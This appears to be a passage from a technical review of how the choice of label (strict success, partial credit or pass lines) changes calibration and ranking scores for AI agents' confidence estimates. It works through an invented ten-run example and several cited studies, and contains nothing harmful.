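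With such conversions, converting the mean result may not give the mean of the converted results. Suppose a program takes 4 seconds, and the agent's change is equally likely to reduce that to 1 second or to have no effect. The mean time is 2.5 seconds, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.6, but the mean of the two possible speedups, 4 and 1, is 2.5. Raising all results below the baseline to the baseline has a similar effect. If a run is equally likely to end 20 points above the baseline or 20 points below it, the mean difference from the baseline is 0 points before this adjustment and 10 points after it.

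Quantiles don't have this problem. If there is an even chance that the reward exceeds some value, there is an even chance that the credit exceeds the converted value, apart from ties at 0 and 1. Gneiting notes that this holds for any conversion that preserves order. This property makes medians and intervals sensible for engineering tasks, and Cole and colleagues asked for both.

### Forecasts of results on hidden cases

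Domain experts wrote the tasks, which cover software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task. They could develop their solutions on provided cases but were scored on hidden ones. Programs, geometric comparisons and simulations, rather than language models, graded the solutions. Each of the 14 models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6%.

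After each run, the same model read the task instructions and the run's log, then forecast the reward on the hidden cases as a median and an 80% interval. It also forecast the reward on the provided cases. In the prompt, Cole and colleagues pointed out the difference between the two and asked for the main risk, which should if anything have made the forecasts more cautious. They analyzed 21 tasks, leaving out four in which the agent's product was a forecast and one that was too expensive to grade on the provided cases.

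All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average (95% interval 18 to 25). The overestimates ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models' 80% intervals contained the hidden score in 55% of runs. The score fell below the interval in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%. Well-calibrated intervals would have missed about 10% of the time on each side.

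Much of the error came from the agents expecting the hidden cases to resemble the provided ones. Their scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, but they expected a drop of only 5.5 points. How much of the drop they predicted depended on the provided cases.

| Provided cases | Actual drop | Share of the drop that agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the hidden cases | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
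| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points | 55% |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 points | 27% |

Two of the worst cases required a model that would work on unfamiliar machines or in new regions. The agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 on these tasks, but the actual averages were 24 to 33.

The forecasts came from a fresh reading of the log, so they might not match what the agent believed while it was working. But an audit found the agent's own estimate in 89% of the runs, and those estimates were 25 points too high. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that the work would not generalize, yet the forecasts for those runs were too high by just as much as the rest. The agents evidently did not lower their numbers enough to account for the risk.

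Part of the 21-point gap may arise because the agents forecast medians while the comparison uses average scores, and an honest median can exceed the mean. About one in seven software attempts passed every check on the provided cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. If a run has a six-in-seven chance of scoring 60 and otherwise scores 0, the median is 60 and the mean is about 51, so an honest forecaster would seem to overestimate by 9 points. This mismatch does not explain the errors in the intervals, which already allow for bad results. Scores still fell below them more than four times as often as they should have.

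Task selection may also have contributed. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a frontier agent's average over three attempts got two thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. An agent whose expectations fit ordinary engineering work would tend to be too optimistic on the remaining tasks. But general optimism about difficulty cannot explain the results on 14 of the tasks, where the agents forecast their scores on the provided cases to within 5 points and still expected a drop of 7 points when the actual drop was 20.

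The size of the overestimate also depends on the ceilings. If every ceiling were twice as far from its baseline, most scores and forecasts would be half as large, and so would the 21-point overestimate. The share of results inside the intervals would hardly change, because stretching the scale moves the endpoints and the result together. The 55% coverage is therefore more reliable evidence of overconfidence on this benchmark than the 21-point gap.

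The forecasts were more useful for choosing among attempts. For each model and task, Cole and colleagues selected the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight and compared its hidden score with the scores of a random attempt and the best attempt. On average, a random attempt scored 25.8 points and the best one 38.0, so a perfect choice would gain about 12 points. Choosing by forecast achieved 41% of that gain, compared with 50% when choosing among the same attempts by their score on the provided cases.

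This can be true even if the forecasts are much too high, because subtracting 21 points from all eight would leave the choice unchanged. The concordance index would not change either, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

Subtracting a fixed amount would not make the forecasts reliable, because the difference between provided and hidden scores ranged from slightly below zero on some tasks to about 70 points on others. A correction learned from a few scored examples, like the one Hsu and colleagues used for text, would probably need examples from closely related tasks, which an engineer with a new kind of problem may not have.

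## How the label changes calibration scores

Whether an estimator is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the label it is scored against. In the ten invented office runs, estimator A's confidence averages 65%, which matches the average credit but is 35 percentage points too high for strict success. Estimator B always reports 30%, which matches the strict success rate but is 35 points too low for credit.

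### Five labels for the same ten runs

The table shows estimator A's scores under four pass lines and under credit itself.

| Label | Average label | Mean gap | Brier score | ECE, two bins | ECE, seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass line at 1 (strict success) | .30 | +.35 | .301 | .35 | .35 |
| Pass line at .75 | .60 | +.05 | .121 | .23 | .23 |
| Pass line at .5 | .80 | −.15 | .101 | .15 | .29 |
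| Pass line at .25 | .90 | −.25 | .121 | .25 | .31 |
| Credit | .65 | 0 | .036 | .03 | .10 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that existing calibration metrics work directly once a standard threshold makes the correctness check binary. But by moving that threshold, a researcher could report that A is badly overconfident, almost right on average, or clearly underconfident.

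ECE is calculated the same way with credit as with zeros and ones, except that each bin has an average credit instead of a success rate. In the two-bin column, one bin holds the five runs with confidence up to 0.6 and the other holds the remaining five. When credit is the label, the lower bin has an average confidence of 0.48 and an average credit of 0.45, and the upper bin has 0.82 and 0.85. Both gaps are 0.03 in size, so the ECE is 0.03, but they have opposite signs, so the mean gap is zero.

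The last column gives each distinct confidence its own bin. Of the pass lines, 0.75 gives A the lowest ECE with seven bins, but with two bins, the 0.5 line does. This is because the wide lower bin combines runs that passed the 0.5 line with runs that failed it, so overconfidence in some offsets underconfidence in others.

Small bins also make binary labels look worse for a reason unrelated to the estimator. Run 8 is the only run with a confidence of 0.5, so the success rate in its bin must be 0 or 1, and the gap is 0.5 whether the run passes or fails. Its credit is 0.5, so the gap on credit is 0. Credit often varies less from run to run than success and failure do, which makes its averages in small bins less noisy. A lower ECE on credit may therefore partly reflect a small sample.

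### How far the mean gap moves

Replacing strict success with credit leaves every successful run's label at 1 and raises each failed run's label from 0 to its credit. The mean gap therefore falls by

share of runs that failed × average credit of the failed runs

In the invented set, 70% of the runs failed and the failed runs earned an average credit of 0.5, so the mean gap falls by 0.35. The estimator's confidence does not appear in this formula, so the fall is the same for A and B. The gap can never rise, and any agent whose failed runs earn some credit will look less overconfident when scored against credit than against strict success.

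The fall equals average credit minus the strict success rate. It would be 34.2 points for the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*. For Comet, the agent that made the video-game slide deck, it would be 62 points if credit is the share of correct steps.

By the same formula, the mean gap divided by the failure rate is the average credit that failed runs would need to remove the measured overconfidence. For the Gemini 3 Pro reviewers tested by Kaddour and colleagues, whose mean gap was 55 points, the failed patches would need an average credit of 0.71. The figure is 0.47 for the Claude Opus 4.5 reviewers and 0.49 for the agents in *Last Step Matters*.

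Failed runs often earn about half credit, so the two lower figures are plausible. But the reviewers would still count as overconfident even with partial credit, because they were asked for the chance that the patch was correct.

### When the better estimator changes

Estimator B gives every run the same confidence, so it cannot distinguish a finished task from an untouched one. It still has a better Brier score than A on strict success.

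| Label | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Better estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass line at 1 (strict success) | .301 | .210 | B |
| Pass line at .75 | .121 | .330 | A |
| Pass line at .5 | .101 | .410 | A |
| Pass line at .25 | .121 | .450 | A |
| Credit | .036 | .225 | A |

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, give an exact formula for such reversals. Suppose two estimators give a run the confidences a and b, and its label is y. The difference between their squared errors is

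(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y

Only the last term contains the label. If the label changes from y to s, the difference changes by −2(a − b)(s − y). Averaging over the runs gives the label-shift formula:

change in (Brier score of a − Brier score of b) = −2 × average of (a − b)(s − y)

In the invented set, a is A's confidence, b is 0.3, y is strict success and s is credit. Runs 1 to 3 and run 10 contribute nothing because their labels are the same under strict success and credit (1 for runs 1 to 3, 0 for run 10). The three near misses contribute (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) × 0.75 = 1.125, and runs 7 to 9 contribute 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.275. The total is 1.4, the average over ten runs is 0.14, and the change is −0.28. This matches the table, where A's score is 0.091 above B's on strict success and 0.189 below it on credit.

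Changing the label therefore affects the comparison only on runs where the label changes and the estimators' confidence differs. Raising the label favors the more confident estimator, and lowering it favors the less confident one. Here, the near misses account for 80% of the shift because A gave them high confidence and they receive most of the credit.

The change is also proportional to the change in the label, so the point at which the estimators tie is easy to find. If the label mixes partial credit with strict success, A and B have equal Brier scores when credit has a weight of 32.5%. With the equal weights that Xu and colleagues used for simulated office work, A scores better, with 0.112 against B's 0.161. Giving partial credit a weight of 40% instead of 30% would therefore change which estimator scores better, and both weights would seem reasonable.

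### The average over all pass lines

The Brier score on credit has a simple relation to the scores at the different pass lines. Suppose a run earns credit y and the estimator gives it confidence c. The run passes a fraction y of all possible lines between 0 and 1, with a squared error of (1 − c)² at each, and fails the rest, with a squared error of c². The average over all lines is

y(1 − c)² + (1 − y)c² = (c − y)² + y(1 − y)

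Multiplying out both sides gives c² − 2cy + y. Averaging over runs then gives the pass-line formula:

Brier score averaged over pass lines = Brier score on credit + average of y(1 − y)

Each of the four pass lines in the table covers a quarter of the possible range, so A's average score is (0.301 + 0.121 + 0.101 + 0.121) / 4 = 0.161. The value of y(1 − y) is 0.1875 for each near miss and for run 9, and 0.25 for runs 7 and 8, and its average across all runs is 0.125. Adding that average to A's score on credit, 0.036, gives 0.161 again. For B, the same sum is 0.225 + 0.125 = 0.350.

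The extra 0.125 depends only on the runs, so it is the same for every estimator. The difference between two estimators' Brier scores on credit therefore equals the difference between their Brier scores averaged over all pass lines. Expected credit is likewise the chance of success averaged over those lines. A scores better on credit because it is far ahead at every pass line up to 0.75. But a user who needs all four parts of the task has a pass line above 0.75, where B is better.

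The same algebra applies to studies of long written answers. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) labels an answer either with the share of its claims that are true or with a separate 0 or 1 for each claim. Confidence in a whole answer is the average confidence in its claims. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, an old model, the method that did best on single claims had a Brier score of 0.178 on claims and 0.033 on whole answers, and an ECE of 10.0% on claims and 5.6% on whole answers.

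The paper concludes that models which appear well calibrated on whole answers perform poorly on individual claims. But part of the difference in Brier scores is arithmetic. If an answer's claims all have the same confidence, whatever its value, their average squared error exceeds the squared error on the whole answer by y(1 − y), where y is the share of true claims. The difference in ECE is better evidence because it does not contain this term, although averaging can also make errors on individual claims cancel out.

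### Lower Brier scores without better calibration

A's Brier score falls from 0.301 to 0.036 when credit replaces strict success. Like any squared error, the Brier score depends partly on the variance of the outcomes, so this isn't necessarily an eightfold improvement in calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, calls the two parts of the score calibration and refinement. To separate them, the table gives each distinct confidence its own bin. Calibration is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and its average label, and refinement is the average variance of the labels within a bin.

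| Estimator and label | Brier score | Part from the gaps | Part from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict success | .301 | .151 | .150 |
| A, credit | .036 | .017 | .019 |
| B, strict success | .210 | 0 | .210 |
| B, credit | .225 | .123 | .103 |

About half of A's improvement comes from lower variance in the labels. Runs 1 and 4 both have a confidence of 0.9, and their labels are 1 and 0 on strict success but 1 and 0.75 on credit. The credit labels are closer together, so any confidence between them would have a smaller squared error.

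B's score hardly changes, from 0.210 to 0.225, even though its calibration goes from perfect to 35 points off. The labels also become less variable, which offsets most of the increase in the score from miscalibration.

Scoring against credit instead of strict success can even improve the Brier score while making calibration worse. An estimator that always answered 45% would go from 15 points overconfident to 20 points underconfident, but its Brier score would fall from 0.233 to 0.143.

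ECE does not have this problem, but a constant, uninformative answer can score well on it. Always answering 65% would give an ECE of 0 on credit, compared with 0.03 or 0.10 for A, although A gives much more information about individual runs.

It helps to compare an estimator with the best constant forecast under the same label. That constant is the average label, and its Brier score is the variance of the labels. The constant scores 0.210 on strict success, where A does worse at 0.301, and 0.103 on credit, where A does much better at 0.036. This comparison suggests that A forecasts credit well. The fall in A's score from 0.301 to 0.036 doesn't show that by itself, because the constant's score also falls.

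### A reversal on factual questions

Feng and colleagues found a real case in which changing the label reversed a choice between confidence estimates. They gave factual questions to two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small version of Qwen3. Each model answered and then stated the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers could keep this raw confidence, replace it with a constant, or convert it with a curve fitted to earlier labels.

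They used exact-match labels both to fit the curves and to choose the option with the lowest Brier score. Exact match accepts an answer only if its wording matches one of the listed reference answers. The fitted curves had the lowest Brier score in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the constant had the lowest in the other two. Human annotators then judged a separate set of answers, after all the confidences were fixed.

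The table gives the Brier score of the chosen options minus that of raw confidence, so a negative number means the chosen options scored better. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Test | Exact match | Human labels | Human labels, with abstentions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 141 answers | −.239 | +.103 (.033 to .166) | +.134 (.071 to .192) |
| New questions, 144 answers | −.121 | +.017 (−.031 to .060) | +.051 (.010 to .089) |

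On the 141 pilot answers, the options chosen using exact-match labels scored much better than raw confidence against those labels, but clearly worse against human labels. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, often because of a paraphrase or an incomplete reference list, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. In every disagreement between the two sets of labels, exact match therefore marked a correct answer as wrong, which favored the less confident option.

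For one correct answer, raw confidence was 1.00 and a fitted curve gave 0.72. The human label marked the answer correct, so the squared error was 0 for raw confidence and 0.078 for the curve. Exact match marked it wrong, so the errors were 1 and 0.518. Changing that one label shifted the difference between the two errors by 0.56 in the curve's favor, before averaging.

The wrong choice would have mattered in practice. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would accept 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 with the chosen options than with raw confidence, and reject only 7.8 more wrong ones.

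Some of the reversal comes from the fitting. A curve fitted to exact-match labels predicts whether an answer will match the list, which improves its score under exact-match scoring. Similarly, a team that uses strict success both to recalibrate an agent's confidence and to score it would struggle to notice that its users wanted something else.

The result was much weaker when the test was repeated on new questions. Raw confidence still scored better under human labels, but by only 0.017, and the interval includes zero. All four candidates had similar Brier scores under human labels, between 0.116 and 0.135, so a wrong choice would have made little difference. In a check on 998 answers from other systems, exact match and another simple word-matching method led to a clearly worse choice, while most other graders led to a choice only 0.002 worse than the best. Changing the label seems riskiest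 when it alters many outcomes in the same direction and the candidate estimators differ widely.

### Abstentions and partial grades

The treatment of abstentions also affected the result. Feng and colleagues left out 37 pilot responses in which the model declined to answer. Counting them as failures raised the difference from 0.103 to 0.134, which implies that the chosen options scored about 0.25 worse than raw confidence on those responses. This is probably because the models correctly stated a very low probability of success when they declined, while the fitted curves and constants assigned a higher one.

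In the repeat, 32 abstentions were enough to move the lower end of the interval above zero. Evaluators face the same choice about whether to include runs in which an agent stops and reports that it cannot do a task. Leaving these runs out removes cases that a good estimator would easily get right.

The human labels in this study were binary, so it is evidence about grading errors rather than partial credit. But Feng and colleagues also tested how consistently language models assign intermediate grades by running four graders twice on up to 427 answers. The graders were least likely to repeat verdicts such as "partial" and "cannot judge", and were far more consistent about whether an answer was correct. Most of the answers that received these unstable verdicts were correct.

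Under the label-shift formula, an unstable grade matters most where the estimators disagree. Suppose A and B differ by 0.6 on a run, as they do on run 4. If the judge grades the run again and lowers its credit from 0.75 to 0.5, the comparison on that run moves by 0.3 toward B. Averaging several gradings reduces such random changes, but it does not remove a consistent bias in the judge's grades.

A finer scale does not guarantee a fairer comparison. Feng and colleagues compared pairs of confidence options on several overlapping groups of answers, 48 comparisons in all. When the judge used a five-point scale, its consistent errors worked against the option humans preferred in 29 comparisons with one model as the judge and in 21 with another. When the judge only chose a type of error and a fixed table supplied the score, this happened in four comparisons with either model. These errors did not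 always change the winner, and every judge made the same choice as humans on the pooled pilot answers.

### Comparing two models on partial credit

The label-shift formula compares two estimators on the same runs. Researchers often compare two agents instead, each scored on its own runs. The agents' success rates then also affect the calibration scores.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, explain the problem with two models that both state the same confidence q every time. If a model's success rate is r, its Brier score is

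Brier score = q² + r(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models always state a confidence of q = 0.9. If one succeeds half the time and the other 70% of the time, their Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.25. The second looks better calibrated, although both stated the same confidence. For overconfident models like these, expected calibration error (ECE) is q − r, where r is the success rate, so it also improves as r rises.

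Switching the label from strict success to partial credit can reverse which of two agents looks better calibrated, because it can raise one agent's average label more than the other's. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but fully completed fewer tasks. Suppose both had stated 60% confidence on every task. Scored against strict success, GPT-5.5 would be overconfident by 47.0 points and Opus by 41.8. Scored against partial credit, GPT-5.5 would be overconfident by 10.5 points and Opus by 11.1, so GPT-5.5 would look slightly better calibrated.

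Yang and colleagues propose matching the outcomes before comparing models. One method keeps only the questions on which both models had the same result. Another keeps every question but reweights the answers so that both models have the same mix of results. A third has both models judge a shared pool of answers. Matching changed the winner in 265 of 720 comparisons of older open models. Of those reversals, 122 persisted in at least 95% of random resamples.

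Most of these tests used right-or-wrong labels, but the researchers also tried two kinds of partial credit, with 500 examples of each. They asked the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to forecast the share of constraints their text would satisfy, or the share of tests their program would pass. The label was the actual share, the same quantity the models forecast.

The table shows the larger model's score minus the smaller model's, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, so a negative number means the larger model did better.

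| Task and score | All results | Same result on each example | Reweighted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints, Brier score | −6.0 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Constraints, ECE | −5.8 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Programs, Brier score | −6.3 | +6.7 | +9.8 |
| Programs, ECE | −8.0 | +5.9 | +8.5 |

The larger model had better raw scores on both tasks, but the smaller one scored better in every matched comparison. The larger model also did better work, satisfying 55.1% of the constraints on average, against 44.1% for the smaller one, and passing 53.2% of the tests, against 31.7%.

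These reversals show that success rates still affect calibration scores under partial credit, but not that the smaller model's forecasts were more trustworthy. Matching can penalize a model for correctly expecting to do well. If the larger model had forecast 53.2% for every program, its mean gap would be zero. But reweighting its results to resemble the smaller model's would reduce their average to about 31.7%, and the same forecasts would look more than 21 points overconfident.

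The raw scores are more relevant to someone who uses only the larger model, since they describe the results that model produces. Matching tests whether a stronger model scores better merely because it fails less often. Yang and colleagues used partial credit as the label throughout, so their experiment does not show how the same forecasts would have scored against strict success.

### Agents scored under two labels

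Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues studied agents. The closest agent data come from Cole and colleagues, whose engineering tasks are scored separately on hidden and provided cases. The agents' forecasts were 21 points above their hidden-case scores on average, but only about 3 points above their provided-case scores.

If the label were the score on the provided cases, Gemini 4 Argon's mean gap would shrink even more, from 40 points to about 5. In the runs where agents had already measured their performance on the provided cases, their estimates exceeded the hidden scores by 18.5 points. That is slightly less than the 20.4-point difference between provided and hidden scores on those tasks, so those agents would have looked a little underconfident if scored against the provided cases.

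The score on the hidden cases is the right label here, because the agents were asked about those cases and they represent how the work will perform in use. The comparison shows that a researcher who scores agents on familiar cases could easily miss serious overconfidence. It does not compare strict success with partial credit, since both labels are graded scores.

*Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) compares two binary labels for the same web-agent runs, one from experts who judged whether the task was completed and one from the benchmark's own reward. A Claude agent's success rate was 10.67 points higher than a Qwen agent's under the expert label and 0.67 points higher under the reward. The study concerns success rates rather than confidence, but if both agents had stated the same average confidence, the mean gap would have made Qwen look 10.67 points more overconfident than Claude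 under the expert label and only 0.67 points more under the reward.

The study also found that correcting each agent's automatic score separately could make the difference between the two scores less accurate. After the correction, both scores were closer to their targets, but Claude's was too high and Qwen's was too low, so the errors no longer canceled in the difference. A researcher who wants to know which of two agents is more overconfident should therefore check the error in the difference as well as in each score.

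Other sources have either partial-credit scores or agents' confidence, but not both. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives each run a weighted average of its subtask scores and counts the task as resolved if that average reaches a threshold, but it doesn't include confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* include agents' confidence but use only a binary label.

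A direct test would need the agent's confidence, the credit and the strict result for each run. Many benchmarks already record the last two, so adding the confidence would take little extra work. Researchers could then calculate every score in this comparison without running the agents again. They would still have to ask for a chance of full success in some runs and expected credit in others to learn whether agents can tell the two apart.

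## How the label changes discrimination scores

Forecasts that are too high can still help pick the better of several attempts, as they did in *OWE-Bench*. AUROC measures this kind of skill by comparing the forecast for each success with the forecast for each failure. Moving the pass line changes which runs count as successes, and therefore which pairs AUROC compares.

### AUROC at four pass lines

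The table shows both estimators' scores on the ten invented office runs. Tied pairs count half.

| Pass line | Successes | Failures | Pairs | Pairs A orders correctly | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict success) | 3 | 7 | 21 | 15.5 | .738 | .5 |
| .75 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 23.5 | .979 | .5 |
| .5 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 | .5 |
| .25 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | .5 |

All of B's pairs are ties, so it scores .5 at every line, even though it had the better Brier score on strict success.

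At strict success, nine of A's 21 pairs compare a full success with a near miss. The full successes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the near misses have 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A scores 4 out of 9 on these pairs, or .444, which is slightly worse than guessing. The other twelve pairs compare a full success with a run that finished two parts or fewer, and there A scores 11.5 out of 12, or .958. Its AUROC is a weighted average of the two:

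AUROC = m × (AUROC against near misses) + (1 − m) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here m is the share of failures that are near misses, which is 3/7 in the example. If A ranked each kind of failure as well as before, its AUROC would be .52 with six near misses among the seven failures and .96 with none. The same estimator could therefore look much worse after the agent improves, if most of the remaining failures are near misses.

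With the pass line lowered to 0.75, the near misses count as passes along with the full successes, so the nine difficult comparisons are no longer scored. A's AUROC rises to .979, although A is no better at telling a finished task from one with a part missing. A would be almost useless to a user choosing among several attempts that all look nearly complete, and the user couldn't tell this from the higher score.

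### Few runs on one side

Run 10 is the only failure at the 0.25 line. If A had given it a confidence of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the AUROC at that line would fall from 1 to .556, while the AUROC on strict success would fall only from .738 to .690. An estimator that ordered the ten runs at random, without ties, would have a 1 in 10 chance of scoring an AUROC of 1 at the 0.25 line, but only a 1 in 120 chance on strict success.

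On hard benchmarks, strict labels usually leave few successes. Only one design earned full marks on the aircraft task in *OWE-Bench*, so an AUROC for full marks would depend entirely on where the estimator ranked that design. No agent passed the electrochemistry tasks in *FrontierChallenge*, so AUROC for passing them is undefined. An AUROC is hard to interpret without the number of successes and failures used to compute it.

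### A reversal on trivia questions

*Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that the threshold for success can change which estimator looks best. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now obsolete, answered questions from TriviaQA, a set of 11,322 trivia questions. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer, and counted it as correct if the score reached a threshold. They calculated the AUROC of six estimators of uncertainty or confidence at many thresholds.

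One of the six measures was negative log-likelihood, −ln P(answer), which is high when the model assigns its own answer a low probability. The others included the model's stated confidence and several measures of how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the others at thresholds below 0.2 but was the best above 0.8.

The researchers object that there seems to be no principled way to set the threshold. This is a fair objection to thresholds on word overlap, where a score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to anything a reader would care about. It applies less to agents, because a customer who needs all four parts of a task has a good reason to set the threshold at full credit.

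The size of the effect also depends on how many scores fall between the possible thresholds. When GPT-3.5 wrote titles for research papers, the overlap scores were less concentrated near 0 and 1 than on the trivia questions, and the AUROCs again varied with the threshold. In *Bank-World*, where few attempts earned partial credit, moving the threshold could change at most 8% of the labels.

### Measures that need no pass line

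The concordance index uses credit directly. The ten runs form 45 pairs, but seven have equal credit and are excluded. Of the remaining 38, A orders 31 correctly, ties three and gets four wrong. Each tie counts as half, so A's index is (31 + 1.5) / 38 = .855. In all four wrong pairs, a full success has lower confidence than a near miss.

Two older measures, Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations, run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Kendall's correlation, in the version that adjusts for ties, is

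τ = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / √(pairs with different confidence × pairs with different credit)

For A this is (31 − 4) / √(42 × 38) = .676. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the confidences and the ranks of the credits, with tied runs given their average rank. For A it is .758. Neither is defined for B, because its confidence never varies.

Rank correlations can be misleading when many runs share a label. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, point out that even a perfect estimator may not reach the maximum correlation. Suppose an estimator put the ten runs in the right order but gave each one a different confidence. Its Spearman correlation with credit would be .972 rather than 1, because some runs have equal credit. With strict success as the label, the correlation would be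 only .798, although the ranking would still be perfect. The concordance index would be 1 in both cases.

Huang, Li and colleagues propose a different measure, the rank-calibration error, which tests whether higher confidence goes with better results on average. Let r(c) be the average credit of runs with confidence c. For each run, the measure compares two shares:

rank-calibration error = average of |share of runs with confidence ≥ c − share of runs with average credit ≥ r(c)|

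The second share uses the average credit of each run's confidence level. For example, run 6 has a confidence of 0.7 and a credit of 0.75. Half the runs have a confidence of at least 0.7, but 70% belong to a confidence level with an average credit of at least 0.75, so run 6 contributes the difference, 0.2.

With each distinct confidence as its own level, A's error is .06 on credit and .22 on strict success. A looks almost perfect on credit because average credit never falls as confidence rises, and the only error comes from levels with the same average. But averaging hides A's main weakness, because the two runs at 0.9 are a full success and a near miss, as are the two at 0.8.

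Ties cause another problem. An uninformative confidence that varies continuously has a rank-calibration error of ½, but B, which is just as uninformative, has an error of 0 because both shares are always 100%. The researchers' estimate from data instead sorts runs into bins of equal size and compares each bin with the others, so it would give B an error of ½ whenever the bins have different average credits. An agent may well repeat the same few numbers, so anyone who uses this measure should explain how they handled ties.

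Rank-calibration error is also no substitute for ECE. The researchers prove that, with binary labels, the two errors can take any combination of values above 0 and up to ½.

### Pooling the comparisons from every pass line

Another way to avoid choosing a pass line is to use all of them. Suppose one run earns credit y and another earns less, z. A pass line separates them only if it is above z and no higher than y, so a fraction y − z of all possible lines compares the two. Adding up the comparisons at every line gives

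pooled AUROC = Σ (y − z)s / Σ (y − z)

The sums cover all pairs with different credit, and s is 1 if the better run has higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. This is the average of the AUROCs at the different lines, weighted by the number of pairs each one compares. For A, the table of pass lines gives

(15.5 + 23.5 + 16 + 9) / (21 + 24 + 16 + 9) = 64/70 = .914

The pooled result is higher than the concordance index of .855 because the index counts every pair once, while pooling counts some pairs several times. Pooling compares run 1 with run 4 at only one of the four lines, but run 1 with run 10 at all four. The nine pairs of a full success and a near miss make up 24% of the comparisons in the concordance index and 13% in the pooled result. A does worst on those pairs, so giving them less weight raises its score.

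Gneiting and Walz published this relationship in a slightly different form. They wanted to extend AUROC to outcomes such as survival time, which medical researchers often reduce to whether a patient lived beyond a cutoff. Their measure weights each pair by the number of steps between the two outcomes, counting only levels that occur in the data. These weights match the differences in credit when the levels are evenly spaced and all occur, as in the office runs. Gneiting and Walz also show that the plain concordance index cannot be interpreted as an average of AUROCs in this way.

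They defend the weighting by arguing that ordering very different outcomes correctly tends to matter more in practice. For an agent's user, ordering similar outcomes correctly can matter more. An untouched task is easy to tell from a finished one, but a forgotten lunch order is easy to overlook, and pooling gives the least weight to comparing a task with that one omission to a finished task.

Scores from these measures are not interchangeable. In a simulation by Gneiting and Walz, a forecast had a correlation of 0.8 with a continuous outcome. The same forecast scored 0.91 on AUROC at one cutoff, 0.89 on the pooled measure, and 0.80 on the concordance index.

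The next table compares the measures on the ten runs. Lower is better only for rank-calibration error.

| Measure | A | B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, strict success | .738 | .5 | Differences in credit among failures |
| Concordance index | .855 | .5 | How far apart two credits are |
| Kendall correlation | .676 | undefined | How far apart two credits are |
| Spearman correlation | .758 | undefined | Distances between credits, beyond their ranks |
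| Pooled AUROC | .914 | .5 | Which pass line the user needs |
| Rank-calibration error, credit | .06 | 0 | Differences among runs with the same confidence |

All of these measures use only the order of the confidences, so halving every number A gives would leave its whole column unchanged.

### Label errors that favor one estimator

Mistakes in the labels can also reorder estimators. This matters for much of the field because researchers often report only AUROC and similar ranking measures. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of these, 146 scored estimators against correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures. According to the survey, papers also often leave the criterion for correctness implicit.

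Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of label error. The first is unrelated to the estimator's confidence, given whether the answer is really correct. Their result for this case simplifies to

measured AUROC − ½ = (true AUROC − ½) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of recorded successes that are real and b is the share of recorded failures that are real. Such errors normally pull every estimator toward ½ by the same proportion, so the ranking survives, apart from chance variation.

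The second kind of error is related to confidence, and it can change the ranking. Santilli and colleagues found an example involving answer length. A common word-overlap score tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are correct. The probability of a whole answer also falls with each added word, so an estimator based on it assigns long answers low confidence. This raises the estimator's discrimination score because its low confidence matches the grader's mistakes.

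The study tested eight estimators with seven ways of judging correctness, on four question sets and four models. When word overlap or text similarity supplied the labels, answer length alone was a competitive estimator. When a language model judged the answers, length ranked last. The language-model judges also agreed most closely with human ratings of 450 answers. But if the same model is both the judge and part of the estimator, its errors as a judge may again be related to the confidence scores.

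Answer length may have contributed to the reversal on trivia questions too, since negative log-likelihood rises with length. This is uncertain because the overlap formula printed in that paper divides only by the length of the reference, so it would not penalize a long answer.

A pass line that is too low for the user's needs has the same effect as errors of the second kind. Suppose the user needs all four parts of the office task, but the grader passes the three near misses. A gave these runs an average confidence of 0.8, compared with 0.45 for the other failures, so passing them raises its AUROC from .738 to .979. If the grader had wrongly passed runs 8 to 10 instead, also three mistakes, A's AUROC would have fallen to .271.

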